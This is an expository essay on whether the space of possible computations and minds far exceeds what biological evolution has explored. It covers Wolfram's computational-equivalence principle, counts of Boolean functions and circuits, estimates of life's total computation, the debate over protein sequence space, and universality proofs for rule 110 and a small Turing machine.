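# Whether the space of possible computation far exceeds what biological evolution has explored

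## The claim, its three parts and the terms it uses

A computation applies a fixed set of rules, step by step, to some input. Computers do this and, on the usual view in cognitive science, so do brains. Biological evolution produced every brain on Earth. In evolution, genes change at random, and changes that help an organism reproduce become more common. Several writers on complex systems and artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the computations evolution has reached are a very small part of all possible computations. Some of them infer that the rest include minds far beyond the human one, and that people or machines might find them.

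The best-known version of the claim comes from Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the mathematical software Mathematica. In *Intelligence in the Universe*, a section of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he rejected the old assumption that only something as complicated as a human being, with the whole history of life behind it, can perform sophisticated computations. He had found that very simple rules can generate very complicated behaviour. This led him to propose the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of equal sophistication. If that is right, sophisticated computation should "in no way require billions of years of biological evolution to produce" and should occur throughout nature. Wolfram remarks that people who say the weather has a mind of its own are already attributing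 something like intelligence to a moving fluid.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram wrote that it's "pretty clear" human minds are not "at the top" of what is possible, though people tend to think, or at least hope, that they are. His argument is narrower than that sounds. By his own principle, a human brain already performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's, and he concedes that there would be little to discuss about "computation in general". A larger brain would instead have more capacity for a particular job, taking in a great deal of sensory data and reducing it to a few decisions. Human brains have about 100 billion neurons, and human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words. Wolfram suggests that a brain with 100 trillion neurons might hold many more concepts, keep more of them in working memory and follow more deeply nested sentences. A system that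 isn't restricted to that job may compute more, but on his account it is no longer "a mind like ours".

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) argue in two sentences for a bolder conclusion, that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They treat the space of possible minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms and observe that human minds can perform only a limited number of these algorithms. They rely on earlier writers, including the philosopher Aaron Sloman and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the claim that the space is vast.

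Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reports a talk in which Wolfram compared undiscovered programs to minerals that lay in the ground long before anyone used them. He said scientists would search for these programs first, and machines would take over once the work was beyond human brains.

### Three claims that can come apart

The passages above conflate three claims. The size claim is that evolved biological computation covers only a tiny part of all possible computation. The capability claim is that the part evolution has not reached contains minds far more capable than ours. The search claim is that people or machines can find those minds with a practical amount of resources.

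The size claim can be true while the capability and search claims are false, as a proof in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) shows. Yampolskiy treats a mind as a program and proves that there are infinitely many. He starts with a mind M whose favourite number is N, then copies it and changes the favourite number to N + 1. The copy counts as a new mind because it holds a different fact, and the step can be repeated forever. If these were the only possible minds, the size claim would be true, because evolution has had only finite time and would have produced a vanishing share of them. But the capability claim would be false, since every mind would reason exactly as well as M, and the search claim would be false because there would be nothing better to find. Another of Yampolskiy's proofs adds a delay after every computational step, one nanosecond longer for each new mind, which gives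 an infinite series of progressively slower minds.

So the step from "more algorithms" to "more intelligent algorithms" needs a further premise about what the extra ones do, and a way of counting them. Yampolskiy's minds form an infinite list, and "the majority" of an infinite list has no meaning until someone fixes an order or a weighting. In a question-and-answer session in November 2025, Wolfram used a trained neural network with scrambled connection strengths as an example of what an arbitrary point in the space might look like. The scrambled network still performs a computation that he considers as sophisticated as before, but people can make no sense of it.

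The part of the claim about search can be false even if the part about capability is true. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would eventually list every mind: go through the whole numbers, read each as a program, and keep those that encode minds. The last step is the difficult one, because Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general method for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A time limit on each test gets round the theorem, but it risks discarding slow minds and doesn't reduce the number of programs to test. Wolfram's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* makes a similar distinction between existence and discovery. It describes the space of all computations as full of capabilities to "mine", and adds that people can use one only if they can first detect it and connect it to their own purposes.

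### Programs, machines and rules

A program is a finite list of instructions in a fixed language. Each program corresponds to a string of 0s and 1s, and therefore to a number, which is how Yampolskiy can arrange minds in numerical order. Program space is the set of all programs in the chosen language or rule format.

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, gives the word "instructions" an exact meaning. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that sits on one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine which rule applies. The rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

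A cellular automaton is simpler still. It is a row or grid of cells that all update together, step by step, by one fixed local rule. In the elementary kind each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a table with eight entries. For the rule that Wolfram numbered 30, the table is:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
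|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30. On the reference site EPFL Graph Search, the table is reduced to a formula: the new value is left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1 and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Each of the eight entries can be 0 or 1, so the program space contains 2^8 = 256 elementary rules.

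Start with a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. The cell to its left sees 001 and becomes 1, the cell itself sees 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right sees 100 and becomes 1. The second row is therefore 111. At the next step the five cells that matter see 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which gives 11001. Two more steps produce the last two rows here:

```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
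    110010001
```

The middle column continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, according to MathWorld's *Rule 30*. In 1990 the mathematician Erica Jen proved that two adjacent columns, taken together, never settle into a repeating cycle. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes of $10,000 each for answers to a set of questions, including whether the middle column alone ever settles into one.

Another of the prizes concerns how much computing time the middle column takes, which relates to one of Wolfram's main ideas, computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is in general no faster way to find its outcome than to run every step. The middle column may be irreducible, but the left edge of the same pattern is not. A row that begins 11 always produces a row that begins 110, so every row from the third onwards begins 110. The table can also be used to show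 that the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. We can therefore work out that the row at step one million begins 1100 without running the steps before it.

A pocket of reducibility is a regularity that allows a shortcut to some feature of an irreducible process. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of these pockets and that brains get by in the world by using a few. On this view, science progresses by discovering more pockets, and a bigger brain can hold more of them.

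Universal computation is the ability of one system to carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable input and enough memory. In *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*, an episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, Wolfram explained that a universal machine can switch from algebra to geometry by running a different program, though one might have expected each to need its own machine. Universal machines can be very small. Yampolskiy cites a universal Turing machine with four states, six symbols and 22 instructions. A machine can be universal however slow it is, so two universal systems can differ enormously in how much computation they finish in a year.

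Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The number 10^13 has a short description, but the shortest description of 10,000 random digits is about as long as the digits themselves. The rule 30 pattern looks disordered, but its complexity is low because the eight-entry table and a row number are enough to regenerate any row. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every output. Yampolskiy proposes using Kolmogorov complexity to measure how complex a mind's design is, which he distinguishes from the mind's abilities.

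### Landscapes and the ruliad

Biologists often picture evolution as movement over a fitness landscape, which assigns each genotype a value for reproductive success and treats mutations as steps between genotypes. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram gives the easy case of a part of an organism that grows in a straight line. Mutations make it longer or shorter, a later mutation can reverse a bad one, and selection can settle on the best length. When growth is more complex, many different steps are possible and one mutation changes many details at once. Searches that proceed by small random changes then tend to get stuck at points where no single step increases fitness. Wolfram had the same problem in his own searches for programs. According to Wolfram Science, the book's online edition, he gave up on stepwise improvement in every case and went back to exhaustive or purely random search.

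The ruliad is Wolfram's name for the combined result of running all possible computational rules. *The Concept of the Ruliad* describes building it by applying every rule to every starting condition for an unlimited number of steps, and merging paths wherever they reach equivalent states. One miniature version starts from the number 1 and allows multiplication by any whole number. One path reaches 6 through 2 and another through 3, and the two merge at 6. In Wolfram's account, human observers sample only tiny parts of the ruliad, and a mind beyond ours would occupy a larger region. "Larger" is more a metaphor than a measurement here, because Wolfram described the work on the formal details as barely begun.

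### What "explored by evolution" could mean

The size claim depends on whether "explored" refers to the designs that selection has tested, the functions that organisms can perform, or the computations that organisms have actually run. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers shows how much the answers differ. Natural selection presumably never tested a brain for this, but a person with paper and enough time can do it for any pair, so the function counts as explored in the second sense. Yet there are nearly 10^100 such pairs, and only about 10^40 organisms have ever lived, by the figure Wolfram gave in the 2025 session. If each organism had multiplied a different pair, together they would have covered about one pair in 10^60.

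Wolfram usually treats designs as the unit of what evolution explores. In *Forms of living systems*, a note to his 2002 book, he argues that the chemistry of life on Earth should allow a vast range of forms, but that natural selection is so weak that it has explored only a limited set. His later experiments use the same unit. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2024), he mutated cellular automaton rules at random and rejected any change that made the resulting pattern die sooner or live forever. He found that this almost always made progress, which is a more favorable view of selection than his 2002 one. Designs are also the unit in mathematical work on evolvability, which covers what selection on small random variations can reach in a realistic number of generations. The record of machine search also counts designs, in this case tested by a computer.

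Comparative studies of cognition count functions. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places living and artificial systems on three maps, one for organisms without neurons, one for nervous systems and one for combinations of humans and AI. It reports clusters of existing systems with large empty regions between them. An empty region represents a missing kind of cognition, whereas an untested design may only duplicate an ability that animals already have. Arguments from universal computation also concern functions, but they include anything a system could do with unlimited memory and time. The capability claim and forecasts of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) must also be about functions, but with limits on memory and time.

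When Wolfram tells the podcast's host that each of us samples "a tiny thread" of the ruliad, he is referring to computations that are actually run. A planet or a data centre has also run almost none of the possible computations, so we learn little about evolution in particular from its small share. Counting arguments differ in the units they use. Some count designs, comparing the number of possible genomes or programs with the number of organisms that have lived, and others estimate how many elementary operations life has performed.

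## How many computations are possible and how many life could have tried

Boolean functions are the easiest computations to count. A Boolean function takes a fixed number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns a single 0 or 1. It can be written as a table with one row for every combination of inputs. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so the table for a function of n inputs has 2^n rows. The output in each row can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. For n = 3, the table has eight rows and there are 256 functions, which are the elementary cellular automaton rules.

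Adding one input squares the number of possible functions. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give the count as 65,536 for four inputs, about 4.3 billion for five and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. Squaring three more times gives roughly 10^38 for seven inputs, 10^77 for eight and 10^154 for nine. Even a three-by-three grid of black or white pixels supplies nine inputs, and each function is one way of sorting the 512 possible pictures into two groups.

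In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how many elementary operations, such as flipping a bit, the observable universe could have performed since it began. A theorem in quantum mechanics limits a system's operations per second to roughly its energy divided by Planck's constant. Lloyd applied this limit to the energy of all the matter in the observable universe, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and multiplied the resulting rate by the universe's age of about 10^10 years. He got about 10^120 operations, on about 10^90 bits of memory. He ignored small numerical factors, and a provisional allowance for gravitational energy doubles the number of operations. If each of the 10^120 operations had tested a different nine-input function, they would have covered about one function in 10^34.

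Yet any single nine-input function is easy to compute. Its table takes 512 bits, about as much as a 64-character text message, and anyone who has the table can look up the answers. People can therefore compute any function in the set, even though no physical process could test them all one by one.

### Most functions are too large to build

With enough inputs, most individual functions also need circuits too large to build. Claude Shannon discovered this while studying how to design networks of switches that meet a given specification, in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). The modern form of his result counts logic gates, which combine one or two signals by an operation such as AND, OR or NOT. Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* that almost every function of n inputs needs at least about 2^n/n gates. Rossman and Li (2019),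 in *DeMorgan Circuits and Formulas*, pair this with Oleg Lupanov's 1958 result that every function can be computed with on the order of 2^n/n gates.

The proof compares the number of small circuits with the number of functions. The version in lecture notes from the University of Washington counts circuits by counting the ways to specify each gate. In a circuit with 20 inputs and 10,000 gates, each gate has one of three types and receives its signals from at most two of 10,020 places (the inputs and the gates), so there are about 300 million ways to specify it. That makes at most about 2^282,000 circuits, but there are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs. Even if every circuit computed a different function, the circuits would cover fewer than one function in 2^766,000. A typical function of 20 inputs needs about 52,000 gates, according to Shannon's formula.

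A typical function of 100 inputs, such as the pixels in a ten-by-ten grid, needs about 10^28 gates. A human brain has around 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Synapses differ from logic gates, but that difference hardly matters next to a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude. At 300 inputs, a function's truth table has about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the number of bits in Lloyd's estimate for all matter. Running a small machine for longer doesn't solve the problem, because there are only enough short programs to describe a tiny minority of the functions. Engineers therefore can't reach most of the space that evolution has left unexplored either.

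The theorem doesn't show which functions are hard. Researchers believe that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, need exponentially large circuits. But the best lower bound that Umans could report for NP in his lecture *Circuit Lower Bounds* was only 4.5 times the number of inputs. So we can learn very little from a randomly picked function about the functions that people can describe and want to compute.

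### Estimates of what life has computed

One way to measure life's computing is to count each base of DNA that cells transcribe (copy into RNA, the first step in using a gene) as one operation. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, combined estimates of biomass and cell numbers with average genome sizes to get a total of 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, with an uncertainty of about two thirds either way. Cross-checks from the DNA content of soil and water and from the Earth's organic carbon gave totals of a similar order. If cells were transcribing all of this DNA at 30 bases a second, the biosphere would perform about 10^39 operations a second.

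Nobody knows what fraction of the DNA is active at any moment. About a quarter of the genes are active in well-fed *E. coli* bacteria, and Landenmark and colleagues expect a much smaller fraction in the wild. They also count every copy of a genome separately, even in clones, so their figure measures activity and is little help in estimating how many different designs life has tried.

*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) showed that the full rate is impossible because, at a minimum of about 10^-19 joules per operation, it would take 10^20 watts, roughly a thousand times the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface. Based on the power that microbes actually use, the paper lowered the rate to less than 10^30 to 10^32 operations a second, or at most 10^47 to 10^49 operations over four billion years.

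*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Such estimates usually treat the neuron as the basic unit, which leaves out every organism without a nervous system. Kurian instead used protein fibres found in the cells of eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and fungi. His group's experiments had found signs of superradiance in these fibres at room temperature. In superradiance, many molecules share the energy of one photon and release it faster than a single molecule would. Kurian assumed up to 10^13 operations a second per fibre, 100 fibres per cell, and a constant eukaryotic biomass since the Earth formed. His upper bound for the history of eukaryotic life is 10^60 operations, compared with 10^40 if only the firing of neurons is counted.

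The stated inputs give a total nearer 10^59, but there are larger problems. The experiments measured how the fibres emit light but didn't show that cells use the emissions to process information. Kurian calculates that a human brain working at the full rate would exchange up to 10^5 watts with its surroundings, while a whole human body runs on about 100 watts. The 10^60 figure is best read as an upper limit that life can't have come near.

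Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, tried to verify Kurian's figures and got very different ones. They counted an operation each time a chemical bond forms or breaks in a living thing. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts of sunlight as chemical energy. Dividing that power by the energy of a bond gives 10^33 to 10^35 operations a second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over the history of life. They say Kurian's ceiling assumes that organisms devote their entire mass-energy to computing, but the published derivation doesn't match that description. Their total is still more credible, because it stays within the energy that life takes in. Their rate is also close to an older estimate by Gorshkov, which *Life's Energy and Information* reports as 10^35 bits a second, on the assumption that organisms compute about as efficiently as physics allows.

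All these totals depend heavily on what counts as an operation. For a single human brain, Lloyd and Reilly get about 10^19 operations a second by counting the neurotransmitter molecules that bind at synapses. They get 10^15 to 10^18 by counting neuron or synapse firings, and only a few trillion by counting the information in the neurons' spikes.

The table compares the totals with the nine-input functions, under the absurdly generous assumption that every operation tested a different function.

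| What counts as an operation | Estimated total | Share of nine-input functions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic steps in all human-made computers, AI included (Kurian) | about 10^36 at most | 10^-118 |
| Firing of neurons in all animals (Kurian) | 10^40 | 10^-114 |
| Transcription of DNA bases (rate from Scharf and Witkowski, over four billion years) | 10^49 at most | 10^-105 |
| Chemical bonds formed or broken by life (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^50 to 10^52 | 10^-104 to 10^-102 |
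| Superradiant operations in eukaryotes (Kurian) | 10^60 at most | 10^-94 |
| Operations by all matter in the observable universe (Lloyd) | 10^120 at most | 10^-34 |

The estimates of how many functions life could have tried differ by a factor of 10^20, but on all of them evolution has tested almost none of the possible ones.

### The dispute over proteins

Proteins are a more biological test, and some researchers deny that the fraction of possible proteins life has tried is close to zero. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Life normally uses 20 kinds, so there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of length 100. Even at a length of 93 amino acids, there are more possible chains than operations in Lloyd's estimate for the universe.

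In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith described all these sequences as a protein space, in which a mutation is a step from one sequence to another. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* credits him with observing that natural selection can work only if functional proteins have other functional proteins as neighbours. According to *Percolation in protein sequence space*, he also asked what fraction of the functional sequences life has explored and how many functional proteins have never arisen.

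Brute-force search could not have covered the whole space. *Mesoscopic Properties of Molecular Folding and Aggregation Processes* (2009) describes a hypothetical process that makes 10^77 new chains every millisecond, using roughly all the protons in the universe. By now it would have tested about 10^98 sequences, or one in every 10^32 possible sequences.

Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, replied that 10^130 is the wrong number to compare with. They first estimated how many sequences life could have tried. For an upper limit, they assumed 10^30 bacterial cells with 10^4 genes each, where every gene is unique and changes into a completely new one every year. This gives 4 × 10^43 sequences over four billion years. For a lower limit, they assumed 10^9 bacterial species with 1,000 unique sequences each, where one sequence per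 species changes every year. They report 4 × 10^21, but those inputs give only about 4 × 10^18. The published figure would require all 1,000 sequences in each species to change every year.

Dryden and colleagues then argued that the number of functionally distinct proteins is much smaller. Experiments and simple models suggest that the identity of most amino acids in a protein matters little. If all that matters is whether each one attracts or repels water, a chain of 100 has only 2^100, or about 10^30, distinct forms. Many proteins also consist of modules as short as 50 amino acids, which have only about 10^65 possible sequences even when all 20 kinds of amino acid are counted separately. Dryden and colleagues concluded that life may well have explored all of functional protein space, and that a second run of evolution would produce similar proteins.

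Their upper limit exceeds both the 10^30 two-class chains and the 9 × 10^42 chains of 33 amino acids drawn from all 20 kinds. But they also describe chains of 100 amino acids drawn from three kinds as fully explored. There are 3^100 of these, about 5 × 10^47, so even the upper limit covers only about one in 13,000.

*CoHSI III* (2018) calls the conclusion "questionable" because real proteins vary so much in length. Some are ten to a hundred times longer than the median, so the number of possibilities is far greater than short chains suggest. *Percolation in protein sequence space* accepts that life might have tried 10^43 sequences and compares this with the 10^400 possible for a medium-sized protein. *Proteins* (2019) used a computer model of evolving proteins and found that functional sequences are a very sparse subset of the space, and that lineages diverge almost at random while their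 proteins keep working.

Later work also supports the other side. *About the Protein Space Vastness* (2020) argues that proteins are only just stable enough to hold their shape, so most changes would ruin them. It estimates that each position can accept an average of about 1.23 amino acids instead of 20, which gives only about 10^9 sequences (1.23^100) for a protein of 100 amino acids. *Physical principles underpinning molecular-level protein evolution* (2024) gives an upper limit of about 10^16 to 10^19 functional sequences. Both estimates are below Dryden and colleagues' published lower limit for the number of sequences life has tried.

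But life can make more attempts than there are functional sequences and still miss nearly all of them. A random draw from 10^130 sequences would have a 10^-111 chance of hitting one of the 10^19 functional ones. Evolution doesn't draw at random, so how many it finds depends on whether mutations can lead from one functional protein to the next. The 2020 figure counts working versions of a given protein, not the number of functions proteins could have.

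Some laboratory evidence fits both positions. *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* describes three decades of work on artificial proteins designed by specifying only which positions attract water and which repel it. Many folded well, and some bound metals or catalysed reactions. This supports the view of Dryden and colleagues that a two-class alphabet can specify much of what a protein needs. It also means that working proteins exist outside the families life uses, and according to the paper, evolution has searched only among sequences close to a limited number of ancestral proteins.

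Sequencing can't yet settle how much of protein space life has covered. *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust* collected about 22 billion protein sequences, or 19.4 billion without duplicates. Estimates of how many natural proteins exist today range from 10^13, in *Open questions in origin of life*, to 10^34, in *Percolation in protein sequence space*. The claim of near-complete coverage is plausible for short chains if proteins that fold alike count as one. For individual sequences of ordinary length, coverage is as close to zero as it is for Boolean functions.

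### Programs, functions and useful functions

Many programs compute the same function, so the number of untested programs exaggerates how many computations remain untried. For example, the 1,000 units in a neural network layer can be arranged in about 4 × 10^2567 orders. If each unit keeps its connections when it moves, every order gives a different design with exactly the same outputs.

Biology has similar duplicates. Dryden and colleagues cite a family of bacterial enzymes that recognise short stretches of DNA. The part that does the recognising has thousands of known versions with almost no sequence in common, although the number of DNA stretches they need to recognise is rather limited. Trying designs at random also favours some functions over others, because random changes tend to produce simple outputs far more often than complex ones, which is called simplicity bias.

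The number of functions also exaggerates what life has missed, because most functions are useless. On the three-by-three grid, a function that reports whether the picture contains a complete vertical line might help an animal or a robot, but one whose 512 answers came from coin tosses almost certainly would not. If one nine-input function in 10^140 is useful, there are only about 10^14 useful ones, and life has performed enough operations to go through them many times over. If one in 10^14 is useful, there are about 10^140, too many for the whole universe to have tested. No one has estimated the useful fraction well enough to decide between these cases, and it would change with the environment and the goal.

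Larger inputs don't settle the question either. There are endlessly many useful functions, such as tests for divisibility by 7, by 11 and so on, but one general ability is enough to perform them all, and to multiply any two 50-digit numbers.

Kurian's figure of 10^36 for human-made computers is a deliberate overestimate, based on ten billion machines that each perform 10^18 operations a second. Lloyd and Reilly put the real rate for all the world's digital processors at 10^20 to 10^22 operations a second, about the rate at which bonds form and break in one human body. Faster hardware will raise these figures, but Lloyd's limit applies to any computer. An AI built from all the matter in the observable universe and run for the universe's entire history would still have tested only one in every 10^34 nine-input functions.

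Life has performed at least fourteen orders of magnitude more operations than machines, but the number of operations doesn't determine which has explored more. Lloyd and Reilly compare the size of the 10^50 operations behind evolution with that of the 10^14 to 10^15 bits of data used to train large language models, and suggest that it is perhaps too soon to expect AI to match the sophistication of natural intelligence. But operations and data are different quantities. Most of life's operations also went into keeping cells alive, so the total isn't an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution.

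A machine may still find things that evolution missed. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* describes natural proteins as a constrained sample of what could exist and presents AI design as a way to reach the rest. A design program can propose a protein that has no living relatives, whereas evolution can reach it only through a series of ancestors that all survived. The program's advantage comes from where it looks, but it covers as tiny a share of the space as evolution does, so we can't use the size of the space to predict which of them will find more capable minds.

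## Universal computation and Wolfram's equivalence principle

A universal machine can compute any of the counted functions when given the right program, so evolution does not have to find each one separately. A person following written rules with a pencil and unlimited paper is equivalent to such a machine, so evolution had reached universal computation by the time it produced humans, if not earlier. What remains to be found depends on how common universal systems are outside biology and on what they can do in a reasonable time.

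### How one system simulates another

To simulate one system on another, we translate the first system's starting state into a state of the second, let the second run, and translate the result back. Ordinary computers do this constantly. Running Python code, for example, means encoding symbols as arrangements of electrons in semiconductors, letting the laws of physics act on them, and decoding the outcome (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025, *Self-replication and Computational Universality*).

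A tag system does the same thing on a scale small enough to follow by hand. It works on a row of letters. At each step it deletes a fixed number of letters from the front and adds a string to the end, and the first of the deleted letters determines which string. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) gives an example by Liesbeth De Mol with three rules: A adds CY, C adds A, and Y adds AAA. De Mol's system does the arithmetic of the 3x + 1 problem, which halves an even number and triples an odd number before adding 1. A row of As stands for a number. Deleting two letters at a time, the system turns four As into two:

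```
AAAA
AACY
CYCY
CYA
AA
```

Division doesn't appear in the rules, and only someone who knows the code can see that the system has halved a number. The same rules turn three As into five, which is half of 3 × 3 + 1, because this version combines each odd step with the halving that always follows it.

The example also shows how much time and space a simulation can take. Halving 4 takes four steps, and halving a million takes a million steps on a row of a million letters, although a million has only seven decimal digits. Because the code uses one letter per unit, the row's length grows exponentially with the number of digits, and the running time grows with it.

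The translation can also perform computation that is then wrongly attributed to the system. If someone had to solve a problem first to set up the row of letters, the tag system would have contributed nothing to the solution. Cotler and colleagues therefore require the encoding and decoding to be computationally simpler than the computation they attribute to the system.

### Cook's proof for rule 110

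Rule 110 is an elementary cellular automaton, like rule 30. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same. Wolfram conjectured from the look of its patterns that it was universal, and Matthew Cook proved it.

Cook's proof is a chain of simulations. A tag system simulates a Turing machine, and a cyclic tag system, which Cook invented for the proof, simulates the tag system. A cyclic tag system has a row of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of strings, which it goes through over and over. At each step it removes the first symbol of the row and moves to the next string on the list. It adds that string to the end of the row only if the removed symbol was a Y.

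Rule 110 can simulate this because it produces gliders, small patterns that travel at fixed speeds across a repeating background and change in predictable ways when they collide. In Cook's construction, gliders in the middle of the row encode the Ys and Ns. An endlessly repeating arrangement on the right supplies the list of strings, and another on the left sends in gliders that fix newly added symbols in place. Cook gives a procedure that converts any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the resulting pattern if and only if the machine halts.

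The first version of the proof seemed to make rule 110 useless as a computer. Its tag system wrote numbers with one letter per unit, so simulating a Turing machine took exponentially longer than running it. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a better encoding. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports that simulating t steps of a Turing machine then takes time proportional to at most t³ log t, and mentions an unpublished improvement to t² log t. If we ignore constant factors, simulating 100 steps takes fewer than 10 million steps of rule 110 under the t³ log t bound, compared with about 10^30 if the time doubled with every step.

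Cook's rule was already universal before 2006, when people learned to use it more efficiently. In 2025, Cotler and colleagues were the first to analyse how long the encoding and decoding take. They proved that both take polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The hard part of the computation is therefore not done in the translation.

### The dispute over Smith's Turing machine

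Wolfram also looked for the smallest universal Turing machine. There are 4,096 machines with two states and two colours (the symbols a square can hold), and he found that all behave too simply to be universal. There are nearly three million with two states and three colours. He offered a prize for settling whether one of these, number 596440, was universal, and in 2007 a student named Alex Smith won it. Smith's *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine* appeared in Wolfram's journal *Complex Systems* in 2020.

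Wolfram Science outlines the proof's two stages. Smith first used a chain of intermediate systems to show that the machine can reproduce the behaviour of any two-colour cyclic tag system for any finite number of steps. He then extended this to computations of unlimited length by filling the tape with an endless series of setups, each allowing a longer run than the last.

The dispute was about that tape. Early definitions of universality required the tape to be blank apart from a finite program and the machine to halt. Smith's machine never halts, and it starts on a tape with an infinite, non-repeating pattern. More seriously, an early draft still needed a separate universal computer to set up each program, as Wolfram recalls in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved*.

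Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to the final version too. In *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* (2007), he asked whether a starting pattern that doesn't repeat could give enough help to make a non-universal machine universal. For example, a machine with one counter can't be universal, but Pratt pointed out that an initial condition which supplies a second counter can make it so. He also argued that Smith's technique would make linear bounded automata universal. These are Turing machines that can use only as much tape as their input takes up. Pratt explained that they have finitely many configurations for any input, so one can always work out whether they halt, which is impossible in general for a universal machine.

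Smith answered that someone would have to restart a linear bounded automaton by hand for each longer run, while his machine restarts itself. He added that the starting pattern takes very little computation to construct, and that a definition of universality that excluded it would be counterintuitive. The logician Cristian Calude (2011) later listed Smith's result among "weak forms of universality", along with Cook's result for a machine with two states and five symbols.

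Pratt's concern is reasonable for Smith's machine but weaker for rule 110, whose background only repeats. Some very small machines are universal even by the strict definition, such as the one with four states and six symbols. The choice of definition affects which universal machine counts as the smallest known, but very simple systems can be universal under any of these definitions.

### What the principle claims

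Wolfram counts any process that follows definite rules as a computation, whether it happens in a computer, a brain or a river. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost all of these processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated.

The principle has several parts, which need different evidence. One is that no process in the universe performs computations more sophisticated than those of a universal system. Wolfram argues that brains can't exceed this limit either, because any explicit computation has to happen as a physical process. Most scientists would accept something close to this part, since it resembles the widely held view that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system.

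The principle also holds that almost every system reaches the limit unless its behaviour is obviously simple. Rule 110 and the small Turing machines support this, since they show that universality doesn't require complicated rules. But a few universal examples don't establish that nearly all complex-looking rules are universal. Wolfram says he believes this, calling it "a very fundamental abstract fact", and describes checking every rule of some type as one way to establish it.

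Even that wouldn't be enough, because universality proofs only show that a rule can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting row. The starting rows in Cook's proof are very elaborate, whereas Wolfram claims that sophisticated computation also happens when a system starts from a simple state, as rule 30 does from a single 1. He describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition.

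### A mind, the weather and a spacecraft

The principle is a problem for anyone who uses Wolfram's ideas to argue that minds far above ours exist. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It sends a probe, the patterns change, it sends another, and something like a conversation soon develops. A spacecraft visiting Earth might similarly exchange signals with a mobile phone tower. Wolfram says the computations behind the two exchanges are equally sophisticated, even though humans are involved in the one on Earth. On his account, the swirls are an "alien intelligence" that differs from ours in its details and has no recognisable purposes.

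If the principle is right, the space evolution hasn't explored contains many systems that differ from brains, but none that are more computationally sophisticated. The weather, a brain and a superintelligence would all be equally sophisticated. The principle supports the idea that sophisticated computation exists far beyond biology, but it gives no reason to expect more capable minds there.

There are also reasons to doubt that the weather is computationally equivalent to a brain. By the standard of Cotler and colleagues, showing this equivalence would require a simple way to encode a program in the air and read out the answer. Wolfram suggests that an electrical storm on another planet might serve as an analog computer for solving equations, but this is a thought experiment and he gives no encoding. A complicated pattern is evidence that a system's behavior is hard to predict, but it doesn't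 establish that the system can do whatever a brain does.

In a 2025 essay on bigger brains, Wolfram says that what brains and neural networks do seems "distinctly weaker" than general computation. General computation can use unlimited time and storage, but a brain has a fixed number of neurons and can feed its output back in as input only to a limited extent. Adults hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, the memory that can be both read and rewritten during a task. Wolfram thinks this limit is one reason people generally can't run code in their heads.

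Wolfram describes a human brain as receiving signals from a few million sensors, mostly in the eyes and skin. Its neurons process these signals in a handful of layers, and a few times a second something like a majority vote decides what to do next with the few hundred "actuators" that move the body. The brain therefore compresses all this input into a single stream of decisions.

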